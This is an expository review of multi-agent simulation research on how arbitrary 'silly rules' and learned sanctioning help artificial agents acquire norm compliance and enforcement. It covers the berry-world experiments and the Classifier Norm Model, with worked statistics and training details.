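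There is some evidence that people generalize from one norm to another. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 violations, such as swearing at a daycare center. Participants then saw how other people had reacted to 22 different violations. In 15 of these, the reaction was gossip, avoidance or confrontation, depending on the participant's group. When asked about the original 17 violations again, participants chose that punishment more often than before. However, the experiment measured what participants would do themselves, not what they expected of others, and it did not test whether they generalize from trivial violations to serious ones. Before seeing others' reactions, participants chose to do nothing 73 percent of the time, so one unpunished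 violation may be weak evidence that a group has stopped enforcing its rules.

Obedience can be weak evidence too. In the model, a scofflaw obeys only in front of a punisher, so seeing one obey proves that a punisher is present. But Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, found that 55 to 70 percent of anonymous participants in their baseline experiments followed an arbitrary and costly rule. If 60 percent of people would obey with no punisher around, seeing someone obey multiplies the odds that a punisher is present by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. In The Monkey Cage, Hadfield raises a similar worry about software assistants that write polite emails. Their politeness is poor evidence of whether the people in the same organization can be trusted, so it adds noise to a signal that others rely on.

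The model also does not explain why anyone would be a punisher. Members cannot change type, so the model excludes the second-order free riding that Henrich and Boyd analyzed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on earlier work by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, who showed that signaling can prevent non-punishers from free riding on punishers. Because types are fixed, a group whose enforcement has weakened also cannot recover by persuading more members to punish, and its members can only leave.

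Another simplification leaves out what may be the largest burden of silly rules, the effort of obeying them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues place the scofflaws outside the group to keep the model tractable, so signals reduce members' payoffs but members never have to obey the rules themselves. The Awá men, in contrast, spend hours every day on their arrows, and some of that time could presumably go to other work. The model also leaves out this lost time because it adds silly interactions on top of the important ones.

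In the 2018 simulations, silly rules helped groups only when signals were a small burden and members were unsure about enforcement. They harmed settled groups when signals were a heavy burden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the density of silly rules, so their results show how a group could benefit from such rules but not how it would come to have them. Later writers sometimes credit silly rules with more than the simulations showed. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on language models, describes them as "essential to the stability of the normative system" and cites the 2018 work among its sources for this.

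Silly rules can arise without serving as signals that a group enforces its rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents watched one another and complied with whatever norms they suspected might exist. They came to share a set of norms without any enforcement, and many of those norms had no function. So finding silly rules in a society is poor evidence that its members need them as signals.

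The model differs most from a newcomer's situation in that all its members can tell from the start which acts break which rules. Each silly rule gives a newcomer another thing to learn and another way to offend people by accident. Li and colleagues use silly rules this way in NormGym, where every rule is deliberately arbitrary.

Group members in the model also punish without difficulty. Köster and colleagues point out that agents in such simulations perceive violations directly and punish by selecting a single action. An agent that sees only pixels has to learn to recognize an offense, approach the offender and aim. Köster and colleagues suggest that silly rules could also help such agents by giving them more practice at punishing.

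## Silly rules as practice in punishing, 2020 to 2022

In the 2018 simulations, every agent already knew how to punish. Köster and colleagues tested whether silly rules help agents that still have to learn how. They described the experiment briefly in 2020 and published the full study in *PNAS* in January 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Its coauthors included Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who had also written the 2018 paper.

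### A poison that works slowly

The agents live in a small two-dimensional world, 33 squares by 12, where berries of 24 colors keep growing back. An agent eats a berry by moving onto its square, and earns 4 points. Berries are plentiful, so the agents have no shared resource to protect. Pink berries are poisonous. Eating one has no noticeable effect for 100 steps, but after that every berry the agent eats is worth 1 point instead of 4.

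An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps, including a pink one at step 100. From step 200 it loses 3 points on each of about 80 berries, or 240 points in all. This large loss is hard to trace to the pink berry, because the agent eats about ten others between that one and the first loss, and nothing on the screen shows that the agent is poisoned.

The training method probably makes this credit assignment problem worse. The agents learn from stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and its first effect never fall in the same stretch. The discount factor of 0.99 also shrinks a loss 100 steps away to 37 percent of its size.

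Each population has 12 agents, eight of which are drawn at random for each episode. Every agent has its own neural network, which starts with random weights and learns only from that agent's experience. The network receives the colored squares around the agent and chooses a basic action, such as stepping forward, turning or firing a "punishing beam". It starts with no representation of a rule or a violation.

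An agent that eats a forbidden berry becomes marked, changing color on the other agents' screens but not on its own. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain why in a draft of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. An agent that could see its own color change right after eating a berry would know at once which berry caused it. The mark disappears when another agent hits the marked agent with the beam.

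The marks do the work of Hadfield and Weingast's classification institution. They show everyone who has offended and leave the punishing to whoever is nearby. The researchers trained separate populations under three conditions:

- **No rules:** No berry is forbidden, so nobody ever becomes marked.
- **Important rule:** The pink berry is forbidden.
- **Silly rule:** The pink berry is forbidden, and so is one harmless berry.

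### When a shot pays

Firing the beam at someone takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the shooter also gains 35 points, much as a medieval Icelander could take an outlaw's property.

| Target | Shooter | Target's loss | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

If an agent thinks the figure in front of it is marked with probability p, a shot earns it 15p − 20(1 − p), or 35p − 20, points on average. This is positive only if p is above 20/35, or about 57 percent. Chasing also takes time away from eating. If the shooter misses out on two berries, worth 8 points, during the chase, p has to exceed 80 percent for it to gain on average.

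Even a correct punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each berry it eats, so the punishment makes up for that loss if it stops the group from eating about seven berries while poisoned. A mistaken punishment loses the group as many points as eating 18 berries while poisoned. Punishing someone for eating the harmless berry prevents no poisoning directly, so a silly rule can raise the group's total reward only by changing how the agents deal with the pink berry.

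The 15-point reward also removes the problem that Henrich and Boyd studied, the incentive to leave punishment to others. The first hit clears the mark, so agents who see an offender compete for the reward. The 20-point penalty keeps them from shooting at everyone. Köster and colleagues suggest that this penalty could represent a second layer of punishment, which they did not model, for those who attack the innocent.

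### Punishment first, obedience later

Training lasted about a billion steps, or a million episodes. The agents without rules never learned to avoid the pink berry, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall at all. In the populations with rules, the agents acquired their skills in a regular order:

1. They stopped shooting unmarked agents. These shots lose points for the shooter, so agents gave them up early, and soonest in the populations without rules, where no shot ever pays.
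2. They became better at punishing marked agents, and the number of correct punishments rose steeply.
3. They began to avoid forbidden berries. Punishments then became rarer because there were fewer offenders.

Agents learn to obey last because they have little reason to obey until others punish competently. An agent that does not know about the poison sees a forbidden berry as 4 points of food. A 35-point penalty outweighs that only if it follows more than 4/35 of violations, or about 11 percent. Quick punishment is also easier to link to the violation. An agent shot five steps after eating the berry has probably eaten nothing since, but after fifty steps it will have eaten about five other berries that are equally plausible causes.

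Agents ate fewer forbidden berries as training went on, and punishments fell too, which suggests that the agents were learning to obey. The time they spent marked also fell steadily throughout training, but this is poor evidence that they were learning to obey, since an offender spends less time marked when punished quickly.

The silly rule doubled the number of forbidden berries. If all colors are equally common and agents eat whatever they meet, one in 24 berries they eat is forbidden under the important rule alone, and one in 12 with the silly rule added. Early in training, the silly-rule populations therefore broke more rules and punished more often. Later, however, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the important-rule populations and spent less time poisoned.

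### Why punishing carries over to another rule

A marked agent looks the same whichever berry it ate. To punish it, another agent has to notice the color, get within range, turn and fire, whichever rule was broken. An agent that has practiced on eaters of the harmless berry is therefore better at punishing eaters of the pink one.

Learning to obey does not carry over from one rule to another in this way. To obey the rule about pink berries, an agent has to recognize a pink berry before eating it, and learning to avoid another color does not help. The silly rule affects obedience to the important rule indirectly, by training better punishers. They punish sooner and more reliably after an agent eats a pink berry, which makes it easier for the agent to identify the berry as the cause.

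Much here depends on the marks, because they show who has broken a rule, and recognizing an offense is the part of enforcement that is specific to each rule. Knowing that hats are forbidden in a memorial building won't help someone notice that a colleague has falsified her expenses. Practice in objecting to hats might still give him courage, or teach him to rebuke people without starting a fight. If noticing offenses is the hard part of enforcing a group's rules, a silly rule will provide little useful practice. Researchers could measure how much the marks matter by giving each rule a mark of its own color, but Köster and colleagues used one color for both rules.

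Some human evidence for a general component comes from a study by Désilets and colleagues, in which participants carried a type of punishment over from one set of violations to another. But they chose their responses from a list, which takes no practice, so the study does not show that skill at punishing carries over.

In a summary for DeepMind's website, Köster and colleagues contrast their approach with game theory, where a modeler sets the payoff for each combination of choices in advance. A player in such a game cannot try to punish and miss, so practice would make no difference.

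### How large the benefit was, and when

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with the important rule and 15 with the silly rule added. They divided training into ten equal periods and compared the total reward of the groups in each, after subtracting the costs of punishment. The silly-rule groups did significantly better in three of the periods:

| Period of training | t (28 degrees of freedom) | p | Significant after correction |
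|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 3.94 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 5th | 3.26 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 6th | 2.43 | 0.022 | No |

Making ten comparisons increases the probability that at least one will show a difference by chance, so the correction lowers the threshold for p from 0.05 to 0.005. The advantage is therefore well supported only between about 300 and 500 million steps, a fifth of the training period. The tests correctly treat each population as a single observation, because agents that train together influence one another.

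In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues report that groups with two taboos were consistently better at avoiding poison, but that this raised total reward only in the middle of training. They mention two possible reasons: upholding a useless rule reduces reward, and some agents may have avoided poison by moving more slowly and so eating less of everything. The 2021 draft calls these losses "a strong counterweight to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world", but the published paper omits this remark.

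Another, simpler reason may be that groups with only the important rule also get practice in punishing, just more slowly. Once they have had enough practice, they would learn little more from a silly rule.

The 2020 version reports further experiments in which the benefit was larger with bigger groups, more types of berry and a longer delay before the poison took effect. More types and a longer delay make the poison harder to trace without help from punishers. Bigger groups make the world more crowded, so agents see more violations and travel less to reach an offender.

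Later accounts have sometimes overstated the finding. Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, a review for psychologists, writes that the silly rule ultimately led to better "long-term rewards". In the experiment, rewards with the silly rule were higher during the middle of training but not significantly higher in the last four periods.

### Whether early punishment explains later obedience

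If practice explains the benefit, populations that punish more at first should suffer less poisoning later. Köster and colleagues compared the number of punishments per episode in the first fifth of training with the time spent poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong across the 15 important-rule populations (−0.79, p = 0.0004) and weaker across the silly-rule populations (−0.39, p = 0.15). In the 2021 draft, the same comparison gave −0.5 (p = 0.057).

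With 15 populations, a correlation of −0.39 is compatible with true values from about −0.75 to 0.15. In the draft, Köster and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be weak because the silly-rule populations all punished a lot early on, which leaves little variation. That seems reasonable, and it makes the important-rule populations more informative, because they differed in how much they punished although they all had the same rule.

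Even there, some populations may have learned faster than others, which would lead them to both punish and avoid poison earlier. The correlation would then appear even if punishment had no effect on obedience.

The researchers also tested agents on their own. They copied each agent at 20 points during training and put the copy, which could no longer learn, in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. They counted how many steps the copy took to eat the berry or shoot the agent, stopping at 30, and averaged the count over 20 attempts. A copy that walked straight to a berry had not learned to avoid it.

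The copies avoided the berries that were taboo in their own populations. Copies from silly-rule populations avoided the pink berry more than copies from important-rule populations did, and they were quicker to shoot the marked agent. Populations whose copies were quick to shoot early in training were less inclined to eat the pink berry later, with a correlation of −0.86 with the important rule (p < 0.0001) and −0.46 with the silly rule added (p = 0.085).

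These tests rule out the possibility that agents ate fewer pink berries only because their neighbors got in the way, since an agent that avoids the berry when alone must have learned to do so. They do not rule out fast learning as an explanation, because fast learners would also stand out in an empty room. The researchers also did not include an unmarked agent among the objects, so a quick shot could come from a skilled punisher or from an agent that shoots at anything that moves. The fall in mistaken shots during ordinary episodes is better evidence of skill.

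### What a control would have to separate

The silly rule gives agents more practice in punishing, but it also gets them punished more often, at least at first. This may teach them sooner that being shot is related to what they have just eaten. In the 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues mention both kinds of learning. The published experiment has no condition that increases practice without adding a rule, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

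Two additional conditions would help. In the first, marked decoys would wander through the important-rule world, roughly matching the number of offenders the silly rule would have produced. Agents could practice punishing the decoys, but nobody would be punished more often for eating anything. In the second, a scripted guard would promptly shoot any agent that ate the harmless berry, and only the guard could see that agent's mark. The learners would then be punished as often as under a silly rule, but would gain no practice in punishing others.

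If the decoys alone reduced poisoning as much as the silly rule does, that would strongly support the practice account. If the guard alone did so, agents would be benefiting mainly from being punished. Researchers would have to compare poisoning rather than total reward, because every decoy adds 15 points to the group's reward without another agent losing 35.

### Practice or information

The 2020 version describes the result as supporting an earlier finding by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The result supports their broad conclusion that a useless rule can benefit a group, but it does not test their explanation. They proposed that silly rules help members judge whether enough of the others are punishers, and so whether to stay. The agents in the berry world cannot leave, and the reward for a correct punishment never changes, so better-informed decisions about whether to stay cannot explain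 their gains.

In both explanations, silly rules help only while agents have something to learn, and are a burden afterward. The settled groups of 2018 knew their share of punishers and gained little from more observations, much as the berry agents gained little once they could punish well. Köster and colleagues say in the draft that silly rules enrich "the information environment" in both cases. But the members in the 2018 model don't know who their companions are, while the berry agents don't know how anything in their world works.

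An experiment could therefore separate the explanations by varying the two kinds of ignorance independently. Suppose agents in the berry world could leave for a fixed reward, and some of them never fired the beam. The researchers could start the others either as novices or as experts that had trained elsewhere, and could either reveal the share of punishers or keep it hidden. The two mixed cases are the telling ones:

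| Skill at punishing | Share of punishers | If silly rules work through practice | If they work through information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Revealed | They help | They do not help |
| Expert | Hidden | They do not help | They help |

Silly rules might help in both ways, since a single rebuke can inform onlookers and give the person who delivers it some practice in punishing.

### From berries to human taboos

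Many societies forbid harmless foods, and most have rules about hair, hats or rude gestures. Köster and colleagues propose that such rules may exist partly because they give people practice in enforcing the rules that matter.

They discuss two older explanations. One is that arbitrary rules are an easy way for people to show which group they belong to. The other is that people often cannot tell which of their customs are useful, so it can be safer to copy the whole routine, useless parts included. Cultures that depend on maize often soak it in an alkaline solution before eating it. This prevents long-term damage to health, but many of the people who do it don't know that. A cook who dropped every step that seemed pointless might drop the soaking. Children over-imitate, which means that they copy behavior that is neither useful nor required, and they often treat the useless parts as obligatory.

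Köster and colleagues accept that both explanations have some merit, but object that a society would still do better to have few silly rules, since punishing and obeying them takes effort. They think the existence of so many silly rules calls for an explanation in which the rules serve a more basic function.

That step is open to doubt, because useless rules can also accumulate when nothing removes them. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* simulated the evolution of norms that told individuals in different roles, such as hunter and forager, to encourage or discourage one another. In the simplest environment, a norm with a single rule could achieve the highest possible payoff. When extra rules carried no penalty, the norms that evolved had more than eight rules on average. With a penalty on complexity, they shrank to one rule, and the payoff stayed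 the same. So the abundance of silly rules may show only that they impose little burden. If they are as burdensome as Köster and colleagues suppose, their abundance is harder to explain, but their benefits must also be larger to make up for the burden.

Taboos can also begin as advice. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) report in *Norms emerge through iterated learning* that a group may at first consider an act unwise, then come to see it as forbidden and deserving of punishment as the belief passes down the generations. A taboo on a harmless berry could arise in this way if somebody once fell ill after eating it, even if nobody needed practice in punishing.

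Köster and colleagues acknowledge that higher payoffs in a simulation do not establish why silly rules evolved among humans. An evolutionary explanation would have to show that benefits to the group can outweigh the advantage of individuals who take no part in silly rules. They suggest that competition between groups would favor a general readiness to punish whatever the group forbids, rather than any particular rule. A silly rule would then not need to bring a net benefit of its own, as long as people with this readiness did well overall.

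However, the researchers built this readiness into the experiment as a reward of 15 points for punishing. They call the reward "hefty" and say they have not shown that punishment will evolve. The simulations show that agents discover sooner that punishing pays if there are more offenders to punish. Köster and colleagues look to other work to explain the origin of the reward, including Henrich and Boyd's work on the tendency to conform. They also conjecture that if agents were marked for failing to punish, others would learn to punish that as well.

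Children may acquire these skills in the opposite order. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, which examines how people learn to follow and enforce norms, argues that early enforcement builds on early compliance. In its account, a child gets used to behavior that adults approve of, feels uneasy when someone behaves in an unfamiliar way, and is less friendly to that person. If enforcement takes little more than this coldness, people have little need for silly rules to practice it.

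The orders do not strictly conflict, since a child usually joins a group whose older members already punish competently, while all 12 berry agents began knowing nothing, and none could learn to obey until some had learned to punish. A newcomer among experts would be punished promptly from the first day, so practice by the others would matter much less. But a group that kept replacing experienced members with novices might remain in the middle stage of learning, where the silly rule did help. The experiment kept the same 12 agents throughout, so it did not test either possibility. Köster and colleagues also acknowledge that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society.

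Another gap is that the experiment tested only one silly rule, whereas human societies have a great many. Adding one silly rule to one important rule corresponds to a density of about 0.5 in the 2018 model, where densities went up to 0.95. Each further taboo would give the agents more practice in punishing but leave them one fewer of the 23 harmless kinds of berry to eat, and if all 23 were taboo, they would have nothing left. The benefit must therefore peak at some number of silly rules, but an experiment with only one cannot show what that number is.

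Later researchers have used silly rules more often than they have tested whether groups benefit from them. In the NormGym test by Li and colleagues, for example, the other members of each simulated community follow fixed scripts and sanctions are automatic, so nobody can get better at punishing.

### Learning only from one's own punishment

An agent in the berry environment learns to obey the rules by being shot when it breaks them. If it sees another agent eat a pink berry and get shot a moment later, its own reward doesn't change, so the incident gives it no direct reason to avoid pink berries. It has to eat them and get shot itself, probably many times. Most of what happens in the group therefore doesn't help it learn what the rules forbid.

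The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* infer the rules by watching others, but the study leaves open what would motivate an agent to comply if it did not already care about violations. The berry agents, by contrast, have a motive to comply, a 35-point penalty, and can enforce the rules without working them out because the marks identify every offender. Without the marks, a punisher would have to judge for itself whether the group disapproved of what it had just seen.

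## The Classifier Norm Model, 2021 to 2023

In the berry world of Köster and colleagues, the simulation's rules fixed which berries were taboo and recolored any agent that ate one. Vinitsky and colleagues removed these built-in taboos in the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), which they released in 2021 and published in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in 2023. In their worlds, an act becomes an offense only when agents begin to punish it, and each agent has to learn what the group disapproves of from a public record of sanctions. A CNM agent trains a private classifier on this record to predict what the group would punish. It also receives a pseudoreward, a reward that its designers add inside the agent, for punishing in line with that prediction.

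### What competing agents can share

Vinitsky and colleagues considered machines with different owners, such as self-driving cars from rival companies. Each company wants its own passengers to arrive quickly, and poor coordination between the cars slows everyone down. The usual ways of training agents to cooperate would require these companies to share a lot of information. Many methods train all the agents together beforehand, with one network that receives every agent's observations. Others let the agents learn separately but show each of them the others' rewards or policies. A company might refuse to share its reward function because it built the function from its users' private data, or because it wants to change the function without disturbing other companies' cars.

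Drivers already correct one another by honking, without sharing any of this, and people and machines can do the same to each other. The public record of sanctions relies on the same kind of signal.

Each entry in the record includes what the potential punisher could see, however, so the record reveals more than a honk does. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine cars streaming dashcam video and sound whenever another driver is within earshot, which in a city would be most of the time. The companies would keep their reward functions secret but share much of their cars' footage.

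### A game with a public record

The formal setting is a partially observed Markov game with a public record, whose entries have the form (i, j, c, z):

| Symbol | Meaning | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| (i, j) | A sanctioning opportunity: player i could punish player j | Driver j is within earshot of i's horn |
| c | The context: what i has to go on when it decides | The view through i's windshield |
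| z | 1 if i punishes j with its next action (a disapproval event), 0 if it does not (an approval event) | 1 for a honk, 0 for silence |

Suppose agent 4 has agent 9 in range and fires its zapping beam, while agent 7 has agent 2 in range and does not fire. Every agent then receives (4, 9, c, 1) and (7, 2, c′, 0), where c and c′ are the images that agents 4 and 7 saw.

In general, the context could be everything i has seen and done so far, but the experiments use only i's current view, which is enough because the agents' colors reveal their recent behavior. In one of the two games, agents plant and eat berries. An agent takes on the color of the berry it last planted, and it may turn gray when it eats. A gray agent is therefore probably leaving the planting to others. The color makes this omission visible in a single image, whereas the Otago programs could detect an omission only by comparing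 whole restaurant visits. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can learn only norms with such a visible cue, and suggest training a later version on short video clips.

The definition also assumes that all players know from the start which acts are sanctions. Real horns are more ambiguous, since drivers also honk to warn one another. In the simulation, an agent can also zap a competitor to get to a berry first, and the record still lists that zap as disapproval.

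### Counting silence as approval

An approval event is merely the absence of a shot, and the agent may simply have been busy eating.

When people give feedback, their silence often doesn't mean approval. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers to teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield, using one key for reward and another for punishment. Of 227 participants, 125 usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones, so their silence meant disapproval. Another 93 usually responded to both kinds of move, and three seldom responded to either. Only six mostly punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones, the pattern the CNM assumes.

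The comparison is not entirely fair to the CNM, because its agents cannot reward one another, so their silence cannot mean that they are withholding praise. The more serious problem is that offenses may go unpunished. Suppose agents punish one offense in twenty and never punish an innocent act. Silence then follows 95 percent of offenses and all innocent acts, so one silence multiplies the odds that an act was innocent by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A learner that treated each silence as approval would conclude that the group approved of nearly everything. The CNM avoids this error through a detail of its training that is described only in the paper's appendix.

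### Training the classifier

The classifier is a small neural network that takes an 88-by-88-pixel image as input. The image covers nine squares ahead of the potential punisher, one behind it and five on either side. The network's output, Ψ(c), lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the scene resembles those in which agents fired.

The image is the same whichever agent in view might be the target, so the classifier evaluates whole scenes rather than individuals. Training uses only c and z, so the classifier also learns nothing about who fired. If one agent fires half of all the shots, it supplies half of the evidence for what "the group" disapproves of.

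In the main text, Vinitsky and colleagues train the classifier to minimize the cross-entropy loss

L = (1/M) Σ [ −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

where the sum runs over the M entries in the record. If the output for a scene is 0.9 and the agent fired, the entry adds −log 0.9, or 0.11, to the sum. If the agent held fire, it adds −log 0.1, or 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore cost much more than confident correct predictions.

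To find the output that minimizes this loss for a given scene, let a be the weight of the entries in which agents fired and b the weight of those in which they did not. The best output y maximizes a log y + b log(1 − y). Setting the derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), to zero gives

y = a / (a + b)

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) use the same fact in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, where a network learns to tell real data from generated data. In the loss above, a and b are counts. If a scene occurs 1,000 times in the record and agents fire on 48 of those occasions, the best output is 0.048.

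A CNM agent treats a scene as disapproved if its classifier's output is at least 0.5. If the output were the raw frequency with which the group fires, it would rarely reach 0.5, because an encounter can last many steps and every step without a shot counts as an approval.

### What an output of 0.5 means

The appendix gives a different loss. From the recent record, training randomly draws 32 entries in which agents fired and 1,024 in which they did not. It averages the loss over each group separately and then adds the two averages:

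L = −λ [ (1/32) Σ log Ψ(c) + (1/1024) Σ log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

The constant λ, set to 0.01, scales the classifier's updates. The printed formula lacks the minus sign, which must be a mistake, because minimizing the formula as printed would train the classifier to do the opposite of what its designers wanted.

Separate averaging gives the two groups equal weight, although one is 32 times as large as the other. So a is now the share of zaps that occur in the scene, and b is the share of non-zaps that occur in it. Suppose a scene accounts for 10 percent of all zaps and 2 percent of all non-zaps. The best output is then

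0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.83

This does not mean that agents fire 83 percent of the time in such a scene. If they fire at 1 percent of all opportunities, then out of 10,000 opportunities there are 100 zaps, 10 of them in this scene, and 9,900 non-zaps, 198 of them in this scene. Agents therefore fire in 10 cases out of 208, or about 5 percent. The method of averaging decides whether the agent regards the scene as disapproved:

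| How training averages the loss | Best output for the scene | The agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Over all opportunities together | 0.05 | Approved |
| Over the 32 and 1,024 entries pooled | 0.14 | Approved |
| Over the 32 and the 1,024 separately | 0.83 | Disapproved |

An output of 0.5 thus means that a scene is as typical of zaps as of non-zaps, so agents fire in it exactly as often as they do on average. If r is the overall rate of firing, the rate in the scene is ra / (ra + (1 − r)b), which is greater than r exactly when a is greater than b. A CNM agent therefore classifies a scene as disapproved whenever the group fires in it more often than average.

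Unpunished offenses are mostly not a problem for the classifier. If agents punish only one offense in twenty but punish innocent acts even less often, the classifier can still tell the two apart. Missing punishments mislead it only if they are unevenly spread, for instance if agents don't fire at some offenders because those offenders are hard to hit.

The standard is relative, though, and this can give odd verdicts. Imagine a group that strongly objects to gray agents, objects somewhat to blue ones and hardly ever fires at red ones:

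| Color of the agent in view | Share of opportunities | How often agents fire | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 25% | 40% | 0.82 |
| Blue | 25% | 10% | 0.43 |
| Red | 50% | 1% | 0.06 |

Agents fire at blue ten times as often as at red, but still less often than their average rate of 13 percent, so the classifier counts blue as approved. It can miss a lesser offense in this way when a greater one raises the average. Conversely, in a group that objects to nothing, it will count any scene that gets slightly more stray shots than the rest as disapproved.

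*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) calls this inflation a serious issue, because people often need a model's outputs to match real frequencies. The inflation is easy to undo when training drops unpunished cases at random. As *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) explains, random dropping changes the ratio of the two groups but not the mix of cases within each. An output of 0.83 corresponds to odds of 5 to 1. Multiplying by the true ratio of zaps to non-zaps, 1 to 99, gives odds of about 0.05, or the 5 percent probability above. Vinitsky and colleagues did not need this correction, because a CNM agent only needs to know which side of the threshold a scene falls on.

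### A reward for punishing with the group

The classifier alone would not change how an agent behaves. The motive to punish comes from the pseudoreward, which applies at every sanctioning opportunity:

- +α if the agent fires and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β if the agent fires and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent does not fire

Training adds this to the reward from the game and adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of both. An agent that never punishes is not penalized, but it misses out on α each time it lets a disapproved scene pass. Henrich and Boyd's second-order free riders do better than punishers because punishing lowers the punisher's payoff. Here punishers can do better, if α is greater than the reward they could have earned in the time a shot takes.

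In most of the experiments, β is twice α, which discourages indiscriminate shooting. If a fraction q of the scenes an agent meets are disapproved, firing at everyone earns an average of αq − β(1 − q) per shot. This is positive only if q is above two-thirds when β = 2α, compared with one-half when β = α.

The agent's policy also receives the classifier's output, which is 1 for disapproved or 0 for approved. The policy is a separate network that processes the current image and passes the result, together with this digit, to a component with a memory of earlier steps. That component assigns a probability to each action. Without the digit, the policy would have to learn from its pseudorewards which scenes the classifier labels as disapproved.

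The classifier uses the image from one step before the one the policy receives. The researchers may have chosen the earlier image because an image of the zap itself might show the beam, leaving the classifier with nothing to predict.

The policy's training cannot alter the classifier. The two networks share no layers, and a "stop gradient" operation keeps the policy's updates from flowing back through the digit. Otherwise, training might turn the digit into whatever signal most helped the agent gather berries, and it would no longer represent the group's disapproval. An agent can still influence its own classifier indirectly, because its shots enter the record along with everyone else's.

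### Where obedience comes from

The pseudoreward depends only on how an agent treats others. An agent gets no pseudoreward for obeying and loses none for doing what it punishes others for. It learns to obey because other agents zap it.

A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark on it. This doesn't reduce the target's reward directly, but the target misses whatever it would have eaten while frozen. The mark fades after 50 steps. If another zap hits before then, the target loses 10 points and disappears from the game for 25 steps.

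A CNM agent learns what to punish from the public record, but it still has to learn what to avoid from being punished itself, as the agents of Köster and colleagues did. It could predict perfectly that the group zaps gray agents and still keep turning gray, because nothing connects the prediction to its own conduct. People are probably different. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that observing sanctions makes a person more likely both to comply with a norm and to enforce it. In the CNM, observing sanctions directly affects only enforcement, and it affects compliance indirectly by making the other agents punish more consistently.

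In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents subtract a penalty from their own reward for breaking a norm, in proportion to how likely they think it is that the norm exists. Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure that the group forbids picking apples in a neighbor's territory, and the full penalty for breaking this norm is 2. Picking an apple would bring a reward of 1 and an expected penalty of 1.6, so the agent leaves the apple alone, even if nobody has ever punished it for picking one.

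Vinitsky and colleagues did not give their agents a similar motive in the published design, though they could have. The entries in which an agent is the potential target show how it looks to others. The agent's classifier could score those images, and the designers could penalize the agent for looking like an offender.

### One encounter, step by step

In the berry-planting game, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, and a berry is worth 2 points if it is the eater's favorite color and 1 point otherwise. An encounter between two of the sixteen agents, A and B, might go like this:

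1. A comes upon B, which is gray and standing next to some ripe berries. A's classifier receives the image and outputs 0.83.
2. Since 0.83 is above 0.5, A's policy receives a 1 together with the next image. It gives firing a probability of, say, 0.3, and A happens to fire.
3. The beam freezes B for 25 steps. A gets nothing from the game for this, but its pseudoreward is +0.2.
4. All sixteen agents receive the entry (A, B, c, 1). If an agent's training draws this entry among its 32 zaps, its classifier's output for similar scenes rises a little.
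5. A's training makes it slightly more likely to fire the next time it receives a 1. B's training makes the actions that led up to the freeze slightly less likely, including eating without planting.

Had B been the color of a berry that the group favors, the encounter would have had different consequences:

| What A sees | Classifier's output | If A fires | If A holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gray agent | 0.83 | +0.2, and z = 1 | 0, and z = 0 |
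| An agent of the favored color | 0.20 | −0.4, and z = 1 | 0, and z = 0 |

A shot at an agent of the favored color is recorded as disapproval, even though A's own classifier predicted that the group would not disapprove. A can still profit from such a shot despite the penalty. If the zap lets A reach a berry worth 1 that B would otherwise have eaten, A gains 0.6 after the penalty. In the other game, where the agents clean up pollution and eat apples worth 1 point each, Vinitsky and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 2, so one extra apple does not make up for the penalty.

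Step 4 lets a norm arise from nearly random behavior. Early in training, the agents fire more or less at random. Suppose they fire at gray agents 1.2 percent of the time and at other agents 0.9 percent of the time, and that they meet both equally often. The classifier's best output is then 0.53 for gray agents and 0.46 for the rest. These outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a shot at a gray agent now earns 0.2, while a shot at any other agent loses 0.4. The agents start to favor gray targets, which widens the gap in the record and makes the verdict more secure. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect. It helps the group get past the start-up problem, because everyone comes to punish the same thing without prior agreement.

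A difference of 0.3 percentage points is too small to detect in one sample of 32 zaps, so the classifier has to learn it over many updates. Until then, agents may judge the same behavior differently, even though they all learn from the same record. The process also does not select for useful norms. If agents had zapped planters slightly more often early on, the same calculation would have rewarded punishing planters.

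### Why the classifier stops learning

Vinitsky and colleagues set the classifier's learning rate to zero partway through training, which fixed its classifications while the policy kept learning. They found this necessary because the groups' early gains decayed without it. They could not establish why the gains decayed, but they suggested two possible mechanisms.

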